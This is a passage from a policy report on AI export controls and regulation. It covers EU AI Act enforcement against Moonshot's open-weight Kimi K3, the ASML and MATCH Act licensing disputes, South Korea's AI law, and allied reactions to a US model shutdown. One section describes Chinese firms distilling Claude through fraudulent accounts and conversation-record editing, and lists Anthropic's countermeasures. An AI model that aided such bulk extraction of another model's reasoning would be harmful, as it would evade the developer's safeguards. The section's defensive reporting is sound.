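That is 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot said it trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion, so K3 would need only slightly more text than K2 to cross the EU threshold. The Commission could also designate K3 because of its capabilities. The FRONTIER Act uses the American threshold of 10²⁶, which K3 would reach only with about 160 trillion tokens, so the bill might not treat Moonshot as a frontier developer.

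### Enforcing the AI Act in Beijing

Moonshot does not need a European office to fall under the Act. A recital lists direct download as one way to place a model on the market, and anyone in the EU could download K3's weights. The AI Office could decide that K3 poses systemic risk and that Moonshot has not met its duties under Article 55.

The Office would first look for Moonshot's authorised representative in the EU. Without the exemption, Moonshot had to appoint one before releasing K3. The representative keeps the documentation and answers the Office's questions. If Moonshot appointed no one, it has broken the Act, but the Office would still have to pursue a company in Beijing.

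Chinese courts would be unlikely to enforce a Commission fine against Moonshot, but courts in the EU enforce such fines. The licence that exposes Moonshot to American sanctions might also make the fine easier to collect. If a cloud company in Helsinki owes Moonshot a share of its revenue under that licence, a court could in principle direct that money towards the fine. Moonshot would have more reason to take the threat of a fine seriously if it wanted to keep selling its next models in Europe.

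A recall order would be much weaker. Moonshot could close its own service to Europeans and take down the weights it had posted, but it could not delete other people's copies. The Commission can order only the provider to carry out a recall, and neither Hugging Face nor the Helsinki cloud company is the provider. Hugging Face has a Paris office and might remove the files if asked, but copies would remain elsewhere.

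European authorities can reach some of the people who use those copies. A company that builds a high-risk system on K3 must meet the usual duties once they apply. If it trains K3 further with more than a third of the original compute, under the guidelines it counts as the provider of a new model. These rules are useful against a careless software firm, but they won't stop a criminal who runs K3 on a rented server, because he doesn't need to train the model further and won't file documentation.

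According to a recital in the Act, early notice to the Commission is especially important for models planned for open release, because compliance may be harder to secure afterwards. K3's launch gave the public eleven days' notice before its weights were released. The Commission's enforcement powers began six days after that release, but even if they had already been in force, an investigation of this kind would have taken far longer than eleven days.

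An open release can also loosen the rules for other developers. Under the Code of Practice, a signatory doesn't have to protect a model's weights from theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. This exemption is sensible because a thief gains little by stealing a model inferior to K3. But it also lets Moonshot, by publishing its weights, lower the security that the Code requires of its European and American competitors.

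### Training on another model's answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, avoids some controls on both chips and weights. It works best when the answers include the stronger model's reasoning. The stronger model's weights never leave its owner's servers, and under BIS's guidance on cloud services, its answers probably do not count as an export of the model.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to put more than 16 million questions to Claude. It attributed over 3.4 million of them to Moonshot. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, later accused Moonshot of distilling Fable.

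The dates limit how much Fable could have contributed to K3. Fable was on sale for three days in June and came back on 1 July, fifteen days before K3's launch. Moonshot could have gathered many answers in that time, but by then it must have finished most of the training for a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Moonshot had much longer to learn from earlier Claude models.

If each of the 3.4 million exchanges ran to 2,000 tokens, they would total about 7 billion tokens, less than a two-thousandth of the 16 trillion in the calculation above. Distilled answers can teach a model useful behaviors, such as planning a long programming task, far more cheaply than its developer could find them by trial and error. But they cannot replace most of the training, which still needs chips, so distillation weakens the chip controls without making them pointless.

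The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at most other tasks. Fable's filters block many requests about attacks, so a model trained on Fable's answers would have had few examples of attacks to learn from. This is plausible but unproven, and K3.1 Pro's results a few months later suggest that any such handicap was temporary.

The AI Act does not directly address distillation. Anthropic's duties cover its own models, while Moonshot's model counts as a new one, with its own provider and its own tally of training operations. A small model trained on a dangerous model's answers could acquire some of its dangerous capabilities while staying well below the compute threshold for systemic risk. It would not acquire the original's filters, which run outside the model. The Commission could still designate the small model as posing systemic risk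 if it became aware of it.

For now the main obstacles are technical and contractual. Zhou describes the steps Anthropic took in October:

- It stopped users from editing the record of a conversation to draw out Claude's reasoning.
- It began to detect bulk extraction, with a stated false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent.
- It limited or banned suspect accounts, and charged for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing usable.

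Anthropic says this cut extractable reasoning text by 90 to 99 per cent. It asked other American companies to do the same, because distillers would otherwise move to the least protected service. David Sacks suggested that such defences might reduce the need for government action.

The US government could also use trade-secret law. In October the Chinese commerce ministry objected to new US sanctions on Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets, and attributed the companies' progress to research and investment. Theft would be difficult to prove when the material is answers that a customer paid for. Violations of a ban on derivative models, like the one in the Senate's bill, would also be hard to prove, since a distilled model contains none of the original's weights and its developer has a strong incentive not to disclose the distillation.

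### The precedent of encryption

Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, and it continued to restrict exports for several years afterward. Companies could generally export only weakened versions, often with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found one in eight days by trying possible values on borrowed computers. A 128-bit key, which Americans could use within the US, has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values.

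US export controls failed to keep stronger encryption software inside the country. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released his encryption program PGP for free in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but brought no charges. The rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition of a newer version. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that source code was protected speech. It withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but in January 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions.

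Woodward and Rogoyski draw the usual lesson from PGP, that export controls struggle with software people can copy at almost no cost, and say that open-weight models raise the same problem. The comparison holds well for a finished model. K3 is even harder to contain than PGP was, because its developer is outside the United States and published it deliberately. The dispute over whether code is speech has also returned as an argument over whether weights are information.

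The comparison with cryptography is much weaker for building models. One programmer could write PGP at home, and any competent mathematician could work from the published ideas behind it. Building a model like K3 takes thousands of scarce chips and a company able to pay for them. Governments can put pressure on the few such companies, and on the chip supply, in a way they never could with cryptographers. Even running K3 takes a server with about eight of Nvidia's largest chips, because its weights fill 1.56 terabytes, although someone without such a server can rent access from a host.

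Weak encryption mostly hurt the people who relied on it, and some of that damage lasted. In 2015, researchers found that many websites could still be tricked into using the old export-grade keys. Restricting a hacking model, by contrast, takes a tool away from both attackers and defenders, so its effects are less one-sided.

The encryption controls delayed the spread of strong encryption, which had some value for intelligence agencies that read foreign messages. Delay may be more valuable with hacking models, because defenders can use the time to fix flaws that the best closed models find before open models can find them. AISI's estimate suggests they have roughly four to seven months. But they need access to the closed models to do this, and for two weeks in June the US order cut off access to Mythos 5 for organisations that were using it to repair their software.

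## How allied states' rules fit together

No country makes the most advanced AI chips alone. Nvidia designs them in California, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch company ASML. The US government can refuse to license exports of Nvidia's chips to China. To stop Chinese factories from making their own, it also has to keep ASML's machines out of those factories, which requires either Dutch help or a claim of US jurisdiction over Dutch goods.

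### The American claim on Dutch machines

ASML's machines print circuits onto silicon with light. The newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and no other company makes them. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of these, called immersion machines, put a film of water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image.

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). In June 2026, Howard Lutnick told the company's executives that Washington believed one might be running there anyway. ASML denied it (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

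A machine built in Veldhoven can come under US export rules because of its American parts, but Reuters reported in 2020 that US officials had checked ASML's most advanced machine and found it below the 25 per cent threshold for American content. The direct-product rule is more useful to Washington because it has no such threshold. It could plausibly apply to ASML's EUV machines, since the company builds their light sources in San Diego. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that a company defying the rule could in theory lose access to American technology, pay fines and have assets seized.

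For years Washington mostly relied on persuasion. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, a 2026 paper by Calcara and Meyers for the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes how Washington pressed the Dutch to stop exporting high-end machines to China despite ASML's opposition. Washington later pressed European governments to control components too, which would have affected the German suppliers Zeiss, Trumpf and BASF.

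### Dutch licences for immersion machines

The Dutch government decides on ASML's licences, because the EU's Dual-Use Regulation leaves licensing to the member states. EUV machines were already on the common EU list, but immersion machines narrowly escaped it. The list covered machines whose light had a wavelength below 193 nanometres, or which could print features of 45 nanometres or less by this formula:

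smallest feature = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and K is a constant that the list sets. An immersion machine uses light of exactly 193 nanometres and has an aperture of 1.35. With the list's K of 0.35, the result is:

193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 50 nanometres

Under the standard formula, the resolution of ASML's immersion lithography machines is just too coarse to require a licence, although chipmakers can print much finer circuits with the same machines by exposing the silicon several times. In 2023 the Netherlands adopted a national rule that sets K, a factor in the formula, at 0.25. This gives a resolution of about 36 nanometres, which brings the machines under control. The rule also set a standard for how precisely a machine aligns one layer with the next, so at first it applied only to the better immersion models.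 The rule names no country, and ASML needs a licence to sell a controlled machine to any buyer outside the EU. The government decides case by case.

Bromley and Brockmann explain that member states may add items to the common list on grounds of public security, human rights or terrorism. Since 2021, other member states have been able to apply these national controls too. Without that option, a dealer could move a used ASML machine freely from Eindhoven to Germany and export it from there without a licence.

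The Dutch and American governments then roughly divided the licensing between them. In October 2023 BIS began requiring its own licence for two older immersion models going to advanced Chinese factories. A year later the Netherlands extended its rule to the same two models, and ASML applied to The Hague instead of Washington for licences. BIS was willing to leave licensing to an ally whose controls matched its own.

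### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement lags

The common EU list follows the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members update their lists once a year by consensus. Russia, a member, reportedly vetoed new entries in 2023, according to Bromley and Brockmann. Even without Russia, agreement would take time, because dozens of governments with different industries have to settle the exact wavelength or speed at which control begins. The lists become binding only when each member puts them into its own law.

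The arrangement's founding document creates a further obstacle because it commits members not to direct the arrangement against any state or group of states. A chip control designed to hold back China is hard to reconcile with that commitment, even if it is written in technical terms.

Governments that wanted newer controls have worked around the Wassenaar Arrangement by adding matching entries to their national lists, for example on quantum computers. In September 2025 the European Commission added chipmaking equipment, advanced computing chips and quantum technology to the EU list, although Wassenaar had not formally adopted the entries. This approach is faster, but it loses the main advantage of a shared list, which is that a company can assume a competitor in another Wassenaar member state faces the same rule.

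### The MATCH Act's deadline for allies

Many members of Congress have lost patience with trying to persuade allies. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match US limits on selling and servicing chipmaking machines in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' machines. The Senate text calls a diplomatic agreement the best path, but the deadline would leave little time to reach one.

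Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch introduce MATCH Act* presents the bill as a way to close two gaps: Chinese chipmakers buy through front companies and subsidiaries, and allied firms sell tools and servicing that American firms may not sell. The Commerce Department would list "chokepoint" machines that China cannot make, such as immersion lithography machines, and nobody could sell or service them anywhere in China. The bill also names five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, whose factories would face wider limits.

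The servicing ban would give the government a kind of control it lacks over chips. A buyer can run an H200 for years without Nvidia's help, but a lithography machine needs parts, software and engineers from its maker. Withholding them would gradually disable machines that ASML sold lawfully.

The Dutch foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the US bill went "far, far too far" and could end ASML's business in China. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) also reports that ASML expects about 20 per cent of this year's sales to come from China. ASML's finance chief argues that the limits would only push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster. ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, but Nvidia's lost market share in China gives the argument some support.

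If the MATCH Act passes, the Dutch government plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and to ask Washington not to enforce the act, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times* that cites Reuters. One possible countermeasure is the EU's 1996 blocking statute, which forbids European companies to obey certain foreign laws, mainly US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. If the EU added the MATCH Act to the statute, ASML would have to break either European or American law whenever a Chinese customer asked for a spare part.

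The Dutch may have to decide soon. The negotiated text of the annual US defence bill, released on 8 December, includes the MATCH Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

### How market access spreads the AI Act

The AI Act applies to foreign companies through their European customers, so a developer in Toronto can avoid it by giving up its European sales. ASML could not avoid the American direct-product rule by giving up its American customers, because that rule works through suppliers and would still cover ASML's machines, which contain American technology.

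Giving up the EU market is expensive, so many foreign companies comply with its rules. Some then follow the same rules elsewhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. Legislators in other countries may also copy the EU's law. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels Effect" in 2012.

EU rules have a stronger effect abroad when a company can't easily split its product by market. A developer trains a large model once, so the safety tests it runs for the AI Office also help it understand the model it sells in Brazil. But it can easily limit a notice that users are talking to a machine to people in Europe.

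Copying the AI Act alone would not give a country the same protections, because the Act relies on other European laws. Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* checked the Act against nine malicious uses of AI and found that it extensively covered only state surveillance. Four uses, including help with biological weapons, had almost no direct coverage, and the other four had partial coverage. The July 2026 ban on systems that make sexual images without consent has since filled one gap. European drafters left many others to criminal law, cybersecurity law or the rules for online platforms.

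### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Its drafters adopted the European idea of heavier duties for riskier uses, but made the duties much lighter than Europe's.

| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banned uses | Nine | None |
| Upper tier | High-risk systems | "High-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, hiring, loans, energy and transport |
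| Check before sale | Conformity assessment | No compulsory assessment; a company can ask the ministry whether its AI is high-impact |
| Compute threshold for the most capable models | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations, with further conditions |
| Foreign companies | Covered if they supply the EU market or their system's output is used there | Covered if their acts affect Korean users or the Korean market |
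| Highest fine | 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for a banned practice | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| Defence | Exempt if the purpose is exclusively military | Exempt if solely for defence or national security |

In Korea, a provider of high-impact AI must manage risks, arrange human oversight, protect users and keep records. As under the EU AI Act, companies must label AI-generated content and tell people when they are dealing with AI. Large foreign companies, such as those averaging a million Korean users a day, must appoint a representative in Korea.

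The Korean law places most of its duties on companies that develop AI or offer services built on it. An employer that only uses AI hiring software generally counts as a user and has no duties under the law, while the EU AI Act gives it duties as a deployer. Much of the Korean law also promotes the AI industry by supporting data centres, training data and small companies.

Korea's compute threshold follows American practice more than European. Its safety duties for powerful models start at ten times the EU's threshold, so they probably would not cover Kimi K3. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least a year. After that, a global company could still treat the maximum fine as a minor expense, though it would have more reason to comply if it wanted to keep the government's goodwill.

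South Korea is only modest evidence for the Brussels Effect. Its legislators were already debating AI bills in 2020, before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and they rejected its bans and most of its penalties. The Korean and EU laws are similar enough for a company to reuse its risk files and labels, but Korean approval would not let it sell a high-risk system in France.

### A constructed conflict over testing a model

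The following case is invented. It shows how an export control could prevent the Commission from using the AI Act.

A developer in Seattle with a yearly turnover of €20 billion sells a model in the EU. BIS sends it a letter requiring a licence before it gives any foreign person, anywhere, the weights or access without safeguards. The version with safeguards stays on sale in Europe. A week later, the AI Office begins an evaluation under Article 92. It appoints a Finnish and an Italian expert and asks the developer for access without safeguards, and for a copy of the weights on a server in Luxembourg within thirty days.

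| What the AI Office asks for | Under the AI Act | Under the BIS letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions to the ordinary version online | The Commission can require it | No licence |
| Tests without safeguards, run from Brussels | The Commission can require it | Licence |
| The same tests in Seattle, by the Finnish expert | The Commission can require access | Licence, because she is a foreign person |
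| The weights on a server in Luxembourg | The Commission can require it | Licence |
| American staff run the European tests and send back scores | The company can offer it, but the Commission need not accept | Probably no licence, unless the results contain controlled technology |

The AI Act requires the company to give access, but US export rules forbid it from doing so without a licence. Under either law, a foreign authority's order does not excuse a violation.

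The company would almost certainly obey the US government. Refusing the Commission could cost it up to 3 per cent of its turnover, which is €600 million. People who wilfully breach US export law can face up to twenty years in prison. The company could argue in an American court that remote access is not an export, but it would not get a ruling within thirty days.

The company could ask the Commission not to fine it for obeying its own government. The EU's Court of Justice considered a related defence in the *Wood Pulp* case of 1988, when American exporters argued that US law allowed their price-fixing. The Court found no conflict, because US law permitted the cartel but did not require it. The BIS letter forbids the access, so the company would have a better argument, though the Court has not said that it would succeed. The Commission must also consider whether a fine is proportionate. A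 company that had applied for a licence at once would be in a much stronger position than one that had used the letter as an excuse.

The Commission could also restrict the model in the EU on the ground that nobody can check its safety. The company would then comply with both governments but lose its European customers over a dispute it did not start.

Several arrangements could avoid this:

- BIS could license the evaluators by name, much as it cleared selected American institutions to use Mythos 5 in June 2026.
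- The AI Office could appoint American experts to work in Seattle, since Article 92 does not require evaluators to be European. They would need to write a report that contained no controlled technology.
- CAISI, the US testing centre, could run the European tests itself or jointly with the AI Office. It already worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on Kimi K3. The Commission would have to trust a part of the department that had written the letter.
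- The two governments could agree in advance that regulators' evaluators get a licence within a fixed time, in return for rules on storing the weights and deleting them.

Existing US licence exceptions would help little. Some cover cooperating governments, but the Commission is not a national government. The military-intelligence section that the June letter is based on also allows almost no exceptions beyond those for the US government's own needs.

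Accounting provides a useful precedent for an agreement between allied states. After the Enron scandal, Congress required a US regulator to inspect foreign firms that audit companies listed in New York, while EU law restricted giving those firms' files to outsiders. The European Commission recognised the US regulator as adequate, and national authorities then arranged joint inspections. That worked partly because both sides wanted reliable audits. Test results for a hacking model are harder to share, because a foreign government might learn from them how to attack American computers.

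### Allied reactions to the June shutdown

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, days after the US order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. President Emmanuel Macron warned that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could stop at any moment, according to Stargardter (2026), in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI* reports that he welcomed US recognition of the danger but called its response "strictly nationalist". He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

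European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that Washington should not discriminate against trusted partners. The order came just as the EU was preparing to join Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on the supply of chips and minerals, according to Bertuzzi's *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) quotes French and Finnish politicians making much the same complaint, and a German member of the European Parliament who wanted the EU to work with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* called the shutdown the arrival of the "kill switch" that Europeans had feared.

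Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disagrees. In *The Anthropic episode*, he argues that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, including Americans. They had no obvious law for a domestic shutdown, so they used export control, which restricts access by nationality. He still thinks nationality is a poor test, because the order shut out a French engineer defending a hospital but did not cover an American criminal.

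His account of the motive is plausible for 12 June. It fits the following weeks less well, because Commerce restored Mythos first to approved American institutions. The motive matters little to the hospital, which loses the tool whether or not US officials had France in mind.

At Evian the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access to advanced American models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance on AI rules, but nothing binding came of it, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. By the NATO summit in July, the US government was still deciding which allies could use the models best at hacking, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*.

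### AI chips in the EU-US trade deal

The EU had already accepted some American terms on AI in exchange for lower tariffs. In a joint statement of August 2025, it said it planned to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres and to adopt security requirements in line with those of the United States, to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States promised only to "endeavor to facilitate" chip exports once the requirements were in place.

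Forty billion dollars would buy a million chips at about $40,000 each. The EU's planned "gigafactories", its largest public AI data centres, would hold roughly 400,000 to 500,000 in total. Private companies would therefore have to buy much of the rest, and the Commission cannot order them to.

The security promise is also hard to carry out. The statement is a political document, not a binding treaty, and it does not define the requirements. If those requirements include export licences, the member states decide on them. Matching US rules in 2025 did not guarantee that the Netherlands would satisfy Washington, because Congress was drafting stricter ones a year later.

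Calcara and Meyers trace this uncertainty to three aims that the US pursues at once: denying technology to rivals, helping American industry and gaining leverage in trade talks. A dispute can also harm allies that have no part in it. In September 2025, the US extended its controls to companies majority-owned by listed Chinese firms. China responded with worldwide limits on rare earths, which European manufacturers need. The two governments suspended both measures after their presidents met in October.

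The Netherlands has tried to stay close to Washington while resisting its export curbs. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* that Sjoerdsma signed the Pax Silica declaration in June 2026 and lobbied against the MATCH Act on the same trip.

### What sovereign AI can buy

Many governments now want "sovereign AI", which can mean anything from training a leading model domestically to running someone else's model on local machines. Woodward and Rogoyski think only the second is realistic for most states. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and the cost of training the leading models has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020.

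Older abilities get cheaper just as quickly. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so today's best model would take about a third as much a year from now. By then, if both trends hold, the new best model would cost this many times as much as a copy of today's:

3.5 × 2^(12/8) ≈ 10

A determined country can therefore get last year's model for a tenth of the price of this year's. The older model is good enough for sorting security alerts or reviewing code, but it offers less protection against an attacker who has the newest one.

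The EU hopes to mobilise €200 billion, including money for its gigafactories. One American cluster, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has about 550,000 chips, more than all the gigafactories combined would hold. Industrial electricity costs about twice as much in Europe as in America, and the chips still come from Nvidia. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects tracked by one index have a foreign partner, usually an American one. The United Arab Emirates got its planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus by accepting US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

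Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that it costs a state tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars to run open-weight or licensed models on its own machines for hospitals, power grids and ministries. They advise storing the weights domestically, since a foreign host can cut off service as easily as a developer can. However, most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips.

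### Could Washington guarantee access?

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allies negotiate guarantees like those that governments use for energy and defence supplies. The United States would publish its reasons for restricting a model, consult allies beforehand, exempt their cyber defenders and offer a remedy if it broke the agreement. Such terms might have kept Mythos available in June to the people repairing European software. The United States would also benefit, because foreign customers would have less reason to pay for alternatives, and flaws in European banks can harm American ones.

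The main doubt is whether anyone would believe the guarantee. In an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic relations, Elly Rostoum argued that the shutdown had shown that Washington can use AI access as a foreign-policy tool on its own. BIS can send a letter within hours, and a new president can abandon a predecessor's political commitment. The guarantee would also be weakest in an emergency, when an ally needed it most.

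The doubters can point to satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. The lesson is less clear for AI, because Europe could afford satellites that last for years, while a leading model needs replacing within months. An ally that cannot build its own leading models has more reason to accept an imperfect promise.

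A promise from Washington would be more credible if allies could respond if Washington broke it. Allies have some leverage, because American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and American chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Withholding those machines would also hurt the Netherlands, so the threat is useful mainly as a reason for both sides to keep talking.

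A copy of a model's weights in a secure allied data centre would be a stronger guarantee than any letter promising access, because the ally could keep running the model if the United States withdrew that promise. The repealed Diffusion Rule would have allowed such copies in its favoured countries, but companies would still have held them and could have been required under American law to switch them off. Giving a copy to the allied government would remove this American control, and the United States would have to trust the ally not to lose the weights or pass them on.
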